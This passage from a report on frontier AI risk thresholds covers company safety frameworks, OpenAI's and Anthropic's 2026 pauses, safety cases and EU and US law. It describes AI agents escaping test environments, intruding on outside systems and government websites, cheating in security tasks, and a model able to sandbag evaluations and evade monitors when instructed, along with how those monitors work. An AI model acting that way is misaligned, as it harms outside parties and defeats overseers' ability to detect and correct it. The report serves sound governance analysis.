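Few of the quantities in such a calculation have a historical record, so SaferAI relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining specialists' probability judgments. It uses a variant of the Delphi method that Saeri and colleagues used. The experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each quantity from these ranges, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible risks instead of one number. Few people understand both AI and how attackers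 behave, so Murray and colleagues also try out language models as estimators, after checking their answers against those of human experts.

The spread can matter more than the central estimate. Suppose the experts think that 0.3 percent is the most likely success rate with AI, but that 1 percent is possible. At 1 percent, the yearly risk is 8 percent, and even with safeguards that remove 90 percent of the increase, the model still adds 0.75 percentage points, three times the limit. The company has to decide whether the limit applies only to the central estimate or to nearly the whole range. Experts on attacks can't settle that question, because the answer depends on how cautious the company chooses to be.

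Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts on such models, found that most current models treat the uncertain quantities as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Suppose that, with AI's help, each of the three stages is equally likely to have a success rate of 10 or 20 percent. If the stages are independent, all three have the higher rate in one in eight simulations. But if all three depend on the same skill of the AI model, they all have the higher rate in half of the simulations, and the average success rate of an attempt rises from 0.34 to 0.45 percent. A simulation that ignores this connection underestimates the risk, especially at the high end of the range.

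The workshop's participants also expected baselines to become harder to establish, because as more attackers use AI undetected, fewer attacks will show what people could have done without it. The first step, listing the scenarios, is also hard because AI has so many uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

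These estimates are therefore guesses too, but they are easier to criticise than a p(doom). Someone who thinks the estimated number of attempts is too low can dispute that figure alone. Some of the guesses will also be tested against evidence. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in cybercrime losses and losses don't rise at all, the modellers have to revise it. Murray and colleagues have done most of their testing on cyberattacks, where they can compare their estimates with such losses. They intend the method to cover loss of control as well, but there is no comparable record for that.

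### What the companies' frameworks contain

Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard). The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The table gives the overall scores and those for analysis, which includes setting limits and turning them into tests.

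| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. Meta did best with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. None stated a severity of harm together with a probability. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't state what chance of such harm would be too high.

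Without that number, a company has nothing to derive its capability thresholds from. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of 2025 frameworks quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for dangerous weapons. xAI did publish numerical thresholds, under which its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. But xAI didn't connect either threshold to a harmful scenario, so nobody can work out from the framework how much risk remains when a model meets them.

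SaferAI's researchers scored companies on their documents, but a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the safety documentation it had promised. The assessment also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers call their standard aspirational, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took other industries decades.

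Companies could still avoid some of the shortfall. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. In risk analysis, it would score only 39 percent, the lowest of the four areas. So a company could improve its governance mostly by copying its competitors, but nobody in the industry yet has a good method for setting a limit on risk and showing that its tests enforce it.

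In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored at 34 percent, so that score doesn't describe its current commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers companies' safety work more broadly. Its expert reviewers gave the nine companies' safety frameworks grades from B− to F, with two receiving an F. For overall safety, Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers also found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The two assessments use different criteria, so the grades don't show whether the SaferAI scores would have gone up or down.

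Companies' thresholds also differ from one another. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that these differences make it hard for outsiders to compare companies or check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and could start a race to the bottom. They propose common minimum thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, derived from expected harm much as in the worked example.

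### Conflicts of interest

In the example, the model passes if its safeguards stop 90 percent of the added risk and fails if they stop 85 percent. The company that wants to release the model would usually produce the figure for the percentage stopped itself. Stelling and colleagues found that only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check on whether safeguards against misuse are good enough, and both left it optional.

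*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from universities, governments, businesses and civil society about such problems in autumn 2024. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
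| AI companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

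The 1.54 rating doesn't measure how often conflicts of interest influence decisions, because experts can easily agree that they *can*. The −1.43 is more informative, since it was the lowest rating of any statement and the experts were rejecting what companies mostly do now. Their neutral answer about a strict rule fits the other ratings. A rule that depends entirely on companies' estimates offers little protection if companies may skew those estimates and nobody has a reliable way to check them.

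Private-sector respondents were less supportive than other respondents of basing companies' capability thresholds on risk thresholds (an average score of −0.08 against 0.70). They also gave weaker support to notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). These differences are suggestive at most, because only about a fifth of the sample worked in the private sector, and not all of them for AI developers. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds are a good tool, which may have made them look more popular than they are.

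### When rivals' models become the baseline

A company that measures marginal risk has to choose what to measure it against. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes two approaches among its members in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). One is to fix the baseline at a point in time, such as 2023. The other is to compare each model with whatever is already available, including competitors' models.

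Most members had adopted some form of the second approach by June 2025. Meta asked whether a model would enable "net new" outcomes that people couldn't achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another company had released a similar system without comparable protection, as long as this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI acknowledged it publicly. Anthropic initially assessed each model against a fixed 2023 baseline, but it could reconsider its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also lets it justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models, a provision they didn't find in the previous version.

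This reasoning is often sound for a single decision. If anyone can already download a model that gives an attacker the same help, withholding a second one protects nobody. A company that held to a fixed standard while others ignored it could lose its customers to less careful rivals without making the world any safer.

The problem appears over successive releases. Suppose companies release ten models in turn, and each adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an attack compared with the best model already available. Each model meets the limit of 0.25 points. But by the tenth release, the yearly risk has risen from 0.5 to 2.5 percent, more than the 2.4 percent that made the unprotected model in the worked example fail. Against a fixed baseline without AI, the second release would have failed, because the first two together add 0.4 points.

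The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and warns that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. Koessler and colleagues describe how the baseline could shift before such a model exists. If companies count the systems they expect from competitors as part of the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

One remedy the Forum mentions is for developers to promise safeguards at least as strict as the current norm, and to share enough information for others to do the same. This would stop a company from undercutting its rivals on safety, but total risk could still rise as models become more capable, since ten equally careful companies could still produce the ten releases above. Someone also has to keep measuring risk against a fixed baseline to notice the rise, even if that measurement doesn't decide whether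 any single model is released.

### Passing every test while the total grows

Separate limits can also make the total risk hard to see within a single company. American regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic releases and blast. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The overall strictness hardly changed, but the regulators now had a figure for the launch as a whole. AI frameworks still treat each kind of danger separately. If a company applied the example's limit of 0.25 percentage points to each of four kinds of attack, a model could pass every test and still add one percentage point to the yearly risk.

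The same thing happens across models and companies, where the gap between the frameworks and the estimates of extinction risk is widest. Hubinger's estimate covers AI development as a whole, so testing one model can't produce an estimate like it, and no framework in SaferAI's assessment states a probability to compare it with. Every model Anthropic releases could pass its tests without anyone at the company having to decide whether a 10 percent risk from all AI development is too high.

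The connection between thresholds and the probability of harm is weakest for the self-improving, unaligned AI that worries Hubinger most. Google DeepMind's framework includes levels for models that might work against their developers, but the company doesn't tie these levels to "explicit risk acceptance criteria" because they are exploratory. The median company in SaferAI's assessment scored 6 percent on its measures against loss of control. Anterola and colleagues derive their other thresholds from expected harm, but they base the one for automated AI research on the observed rate of AI progress. A threshold based on speed doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is once AI development reaches it, though it may be the best anyone can do at present.

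A limit on total risk also couldn't be enforced just by making the test for each model stricter. Suppose governments allowed AI development as a whole to add a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and five companies each released four major models a year. If the risk were divided equally, each model could add 0.005 percent. Experts who can't agree whether an attack would succeed 0.3 or 1 percent of the time can't tell a model that adds 0.005 percent from one that adds 0.05 percent. Someone would have to estimate the total directly, from how quickly abilities are growing and how well safeguards are keeping up, and then slow down every developer if the estimate was too high.

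No single company can do this. Developers know what their own models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic mainly justified rewriting its policy in February 2026 on the grounds that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. The first section of Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out recommendations for the whole industry, which the company cannot impose on its rivals.

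## Who decides when a threshold is reached, and what companies have done

A threshold has no effect unless someone judges that a model has reached it and has the power to stop the work. Frontier developers mostly leave both decisions to their own staff. They began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Each company designed its own process for making these decisions.

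### The chain of decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general stated that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it.

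The framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risk assessments under Californian and European law, applies mainly to models the company has already released.

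Anthropic leaves the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its scaling policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are above them. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors. Since February 2026 the policy has called for regular risk reports. In some cases an outside reviewer must examine a report with few or no redactions and publish an assessment.

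Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 gives the decision to internal councils. If a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, it can go into general release only after a council accepts the argument that its safeguards are adequate. The company aims to tell governments about a model that poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, but the council's decision doesn't need government approval.

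At all three companies, executives with a stake in the model's success decide whether it is safe enough. Outsiders may test the model or review the decision, but they usually depend on the company for access.

### Who holds the positions at OpenAI

OpenAI changed its side of this arrangement several times in 2026. It merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, then announced his departure. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, the newsletter writer aidatumpoint considers the reporting line more important than the departure. Chen's memo on the merger acknowledged that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner after training. Safety staff inside the research organisation may learn of a dangerous training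 run earlier, but they now report to the executive whose job is to produce new models.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the Financial Times had described this same arrangement. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people doing the same work in separate groups still count as a team.

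Paul Christiano's appointment in September strengthened oversight at OpenAI. He joined the board and its safety committee, which oversees the company's safety decisions. He has put his own p(doom) at 46 percent, and Axios reports that he shares the fear of AI entering a rapid cycle of self-improvement. He can ask for evidence and argue for a halt, but he is one member of the committee, and the company's leadership still makes the everyday decisions.

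### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. Each halt had a different trigger and covered different work.

| When | Trigger | What stopped | Cost | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Delays to research | New controls for each workload |
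| From August 7 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model | Astra work without stricter controls | Delays; extra computing power for monitoring | Meeting those controls |
| Announced August 18 | Both of the above | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks; the largest planned run until August 28 | Delays to training | Stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
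| September 20 to October 1 | A research agent reached an outside service without permission | Training, evaluation and tool use of the latest models | 11 days and an abandoned training run | Confidence in additional safeguards |

In its announcements, OpenAI did not name anyone who made these decisions. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would advise on the Critical threshold and the leadership would decide, but OpenAI did not publish the group's advice.

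The July incident affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all while safeguards were deliberately lowered. OpenAI immediately paused the affected kinds of research runs, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It did not need a capability threshold to do this, because the agents had already done the harm.

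The August 7 decision did involve a threshold, the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of tests, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

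That wording favours caution. If OpenAI had waited until September 1, when it had proof that Astra was Critical, development would have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks. But the pause was narrower than many headlines suggested, because Astra work that met the new requirements could continue.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. The Associated Press dates the pause to July, so it may have begun before the Astra announcement. Sam Altman explained that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to suggest that Astra itself showed signs of misalignment. But the evidence OpenAI published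 on Astra that month concerned the model's abilities, and in September the company called Astra its most aligned model to date.

### The cost of watching the models

The pauses also led to a permanent expense, OpenAI's new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and, where available, its written reasoning.

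OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors (running a model, as opposed to updating it). If a team has a fixed computing budget for both, about 83 percent (1/1.2) is left for the work itself. A spokesperson said OpenAI wouldn't pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

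The monitoring also changed who can stop a run. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. They can do so without establishing that the model is dangerous or waiting for the board. An hour could still pass between detection and a pause, which is a long time for an agent that can attack other computers.

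### Releasing a model at the Critical level

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Astra could have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the protections of both.

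OpenAI released Astra two days later. Reaching the framework's highest level raised the standard for safeguards but didn't prevent a release. The company initially restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to selected testers, and judged that its safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

The published figures help to show how much judgment that involved. In tests where people try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

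1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. But the refusal rate alone can't show that the remaining risk is small.

OpenAI also tested what the models would do without a malicious user. It gave them very hard security tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but a clean record can't rule out rare misbehavior. A model that misbehaves once in 100 tests on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 without misbehaving. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million times, OpenAI would need about three million tests without a failure, and the model would have to behave the same way outside them.

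Checking whether the model would do so is harder for Astra than for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did this without being told to, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Even so, any misbehaviour would be harder to catch in the model OpenAI was releasing. Fortune (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere had already shown that written reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives.

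### The September halt

On September 20, an agent searching for information in a research environment got around its network restrictions and reached an outside service. According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on OpenAI's disclosure, an automated alert came within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the event less serious than the July one but still halted training, evaluation and tool use of its latest models. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running.

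OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which this happened. The agent had attempted to escape even though its reward system already penalised such escapes, so the company planned a new run with more alignment training. This was probably more expensive than closing the gap in the network, but more useful if the behaviour came from training.

The public learned of the halt on September 25, a few hours after OpenAI said it was reviewing other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press report (Condon, 2026), connects the halt with that disclosure. OpenAI later said the halt began on September 20, which fits the research incident better. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards",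 and that it expected to pause again.

An outsider can't check whether that condition has been met, because it depends on OpenAI's own confidence. The August conditions were somewhat more concrete, since an auditor with access could check whether a workload was isolated from the internet. On October 23, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models under tighter controls.

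OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This improves on contacting separate teams, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated monitor gives the order. The system doesn't shorten the time needed to notice a problem or decide that it is serious.

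### What Anthropic withheld and suspended

Anthropic made a stricter release decision than OpenAI did with Astra. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, largely because the model could discover and exploit software flaws. Anthropic wanted these organisations to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It stated that its scaling policy had not required it to withhold the model.

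Two developers can respond differently to similar abilities. OpenAI released Astra widely with filters and withheld certain functions, while Anthropic withheld its whole model from general release. Withholding a model protects the public even if its filters fail, but it also denies the model to defenders who aren't on the access list, and it doesn't reduce the danger from the company's internal use.

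In August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, but the company did slow some work. Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which models had reached real systems outside the test. It moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused nonessential training.

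Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. Unlike a p(doom), this is a measured frequency. It would be reassuringly low if the company ran only a few tests, but a million runs a month would produce about 21 incidents. The rate doesn't measure how bad the worst of them might be. Outside organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions and learned of them from Anthropic.

On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Losing that access is inconvenient and also has a safety drawback, because a model may behave differently when it can reach only a simulated internet. Anthropic accepted less realistic tests to make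 them less likely to hurt anybody.

### Safety cases

On September 28, after that month's halt, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that structured safety documentation from its staff "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the document would be a safety case, the evidence-based argument that nuclear operators must make for their plants. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

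A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a particular training run won't cause serious harm outside the company. The authors divide the claim into narrower ones and attach evidence to each. Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account in the Chinese financial press, describes three things that OpenAI's cases should cover:

- Alignment training. The team must look for flaws in the training tasks that would reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
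- Containment. The team must secure both the test environment and the infrastructure around it, and keep attacking them to find weaknesses.
- Monitoring. The system must catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run must stop automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

The burden of proof falls on the people who want to train the model. Another staff member looks for holes in their case and writes a dissent report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is held accountable for the case in performance reviews. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that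 relies on that case.

Giving each reviewer a veto matters when reviewers disagree. Suppose a case has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers has a 50 percent chance of spotting it. If one veto is enough, they stop the run 87.5 percent of the time, but if two must agree, they stop it 50 percent of the time. The advantage shrinks if the reviewers share blind spots, and all three work for OpenAI, read the same document and want the company to succeed.

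People who write a safety case can also wrongly convince themselves that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, although the fleet had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find the evidence they are looking for. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible response to this problem, provided its author has enough time and access and doesn't suffer for delaying a colleague's project.

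AI training is also difficult to cover with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which aims to rethink the foundations of AI safety cases, ties the argument to deployment "in a given context". A nuclear operator can describe its reactor in advance, but training changes the model, so the safety case has to cover abilities and habits that the model doesn't have yet, and it would need regular revision during the run. Alignment tests and monitoring may also fail together, since a model that recognises tests and hides its reasoning would weaken the evidence from both.

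Outside review would help with the conflict of interest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to share their safety cases and support third parties able to examine them. OpenAI's guidelines give the board's safety committee access and require that auditors be able to see enough to verify the argument. The guidelines also call for public reports after investigations of serious misalignment. These provisions would let outsiders find mistakes, but none gives them a nuclear regulator's power to refuse permission.

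### Whether a probability drove any of these decisions

OpenAI gave no probability of catastrophe in any of its announcements of the summer and autumn pauses. An intrusion caused the first halt, capability tests led to the restrictions on Astra, and the September halt followed an escape that did little or no damage. Anthropic likewise withheld Mythos because of the model's capabilities, and suspended internet access because of its models' past actions.

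OpenAI still made probability judgments, but it didn't put numbers on them. "Cannot rule out" implies that OpenAI thought Critical abilities likely enough to matter, and "sufficiently minimize" implies that some remaining risk is acceptable.

Relying on tests and incidents is practical because staff can observe them and respond within minutes. The September escape, by contrast, would hardly have changed a sensible person's p(doom). A company that waited for its leaders to agree on a probability would have reacted far too slowly in all of these cases.

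This approach works best for dangers that are preceded by a warning people can survive. Cyberattacks fit that description because a model usually fails at hard targets before it succeeds, and its early escapes may cause limited damage. The self-improving AI that worries Hubinger might not fit it, because the first unmistakable incident could come too late. High risk estimates may have influenced OpenAI indirectly, for example through its choice of Christiano as a director. But its published conditions for resuming covered isolation, monitoring and the behaviour of particular models, not the overall risk of building superintelligence.

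## What the law requires of companies and governments

The law left OpenAI free to decide when its September halt could end. European and American statutes require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, explain how they decide what risk is acceptable, and report some of this to a government. As of December 2026, none of these statutes limits the probability of catastrophe that a company may accept.

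### Europe's duty to justify going ahead

The European Union's AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies can meet this duty by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety and security chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

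A company that has signed that chapter goes through these steps before it releases a model:

1. Identify the systemic risks. The company must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.
2. Estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk. The estimate may be a number, but a verbal rating such as "unlikely" is also allowed.
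3. Define acceptance criteria. These are usually tiers of model ability that evaluators can measure, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.
4. Compare the model with the criteria, allowing a safety margin.
5. Go ahead only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise the company must add safeguards and assess the model again, or keep it off the market.
6. Justify the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. According to BCLP, a law firm, the office must receive this report before the model goes on the market.

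The safety margin covers what the tests may have missed. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, lists gaps in the evaluations and the chance that users get around the safeguards as reasons for the margin. Suppose a company's tier for biological weapons starts at a score of 40 percent on some test. If its evaluators think they may have missed eight percentage points of ability, and that better tools could add five more after release, the company should treat any model that scores above 27 percent as having reached the tier.

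The report must also describe the conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. This gives the AI Office something definite to check later, unlike OpenAI's promise to resume training once it felt confident.

The Code attaches a duty to a risk estimate, because a company that has judged a risk unacceptable may not proceed. But the company writes the criteria for that judgment and must explain why they keep risk acceptable. The Code doesn't define "acceptable" with a number, so a company that tolerated a 1 percent yearly chance of a thousand deaths would not exceed any limit in the Code, although the AI Office could reject its reasoning.

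Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Such an order could be very expensive for an American developer, but it wouldn't by itself stop the developer from training the model in California and using it there.

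### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

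The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a June 2026 federal draft bill left out the words "single incident", which appear in the state laws. Because of those words, if a model helped with 30 separate attacks that each killed 40 people, California law would not count any of them as a catastrophe, despite the 1,200 deaths. The definition also has no higher tiers, so a risk of killing 51 people and a risk of killing everyone fall into the same legal category.

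Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have most of the duties. They must:

- publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities, and follow it
- publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months
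- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The law also protects employees who report certain dangers. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer therefore can't safely tell the public that a model's risk is negligible if it has assessed the risk as more than negligible.

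The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Going by Todd's figure of $100 billion a year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning that much about every five minutes in July 2026. The publicity of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties will go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state that has enacted a frontier AI law built on transparency, safety frameworks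 and incident reporting.

| Law | Harm it covers | Who first decides what risk is acceptable | Limit on probability | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Systemic risks, with no fixed number of deaths | The company, subject to the Commission's review | None | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| California | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The company | None | $1 million per violation |
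| New York, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | The company | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

Fifty deaths and $1 billion are limits on severity, but a risk threshold also needs a limit on probability. Britain's draft nuclear rules include ceilings on yearly probability. In California, a company could comply with the law by publishing and following a framework that tolerated a 5 percent chance of an accident with 100 deaths. Legislators seem to have relied on customers, journalists and voters to punish a company that published anything so alarming. But companies can avoid that reaction by not stating a probability, as nearly all of them do.

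California also requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards. This requirement would be more helpful if good standards existed. Ziosi and colleagues found that most AI risk management standards were written before frontier AI, for systems built for narrow purposes.

### What would trigger federal action

No U.S. federal statute specifically addresses catastrophic risk from frontier AI. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

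*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills that members of Congress had proposed by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ most in what must happen before the government can intervene.

| Bill | Status | What triggers action | Who tests the models |
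|---|---|---|---|
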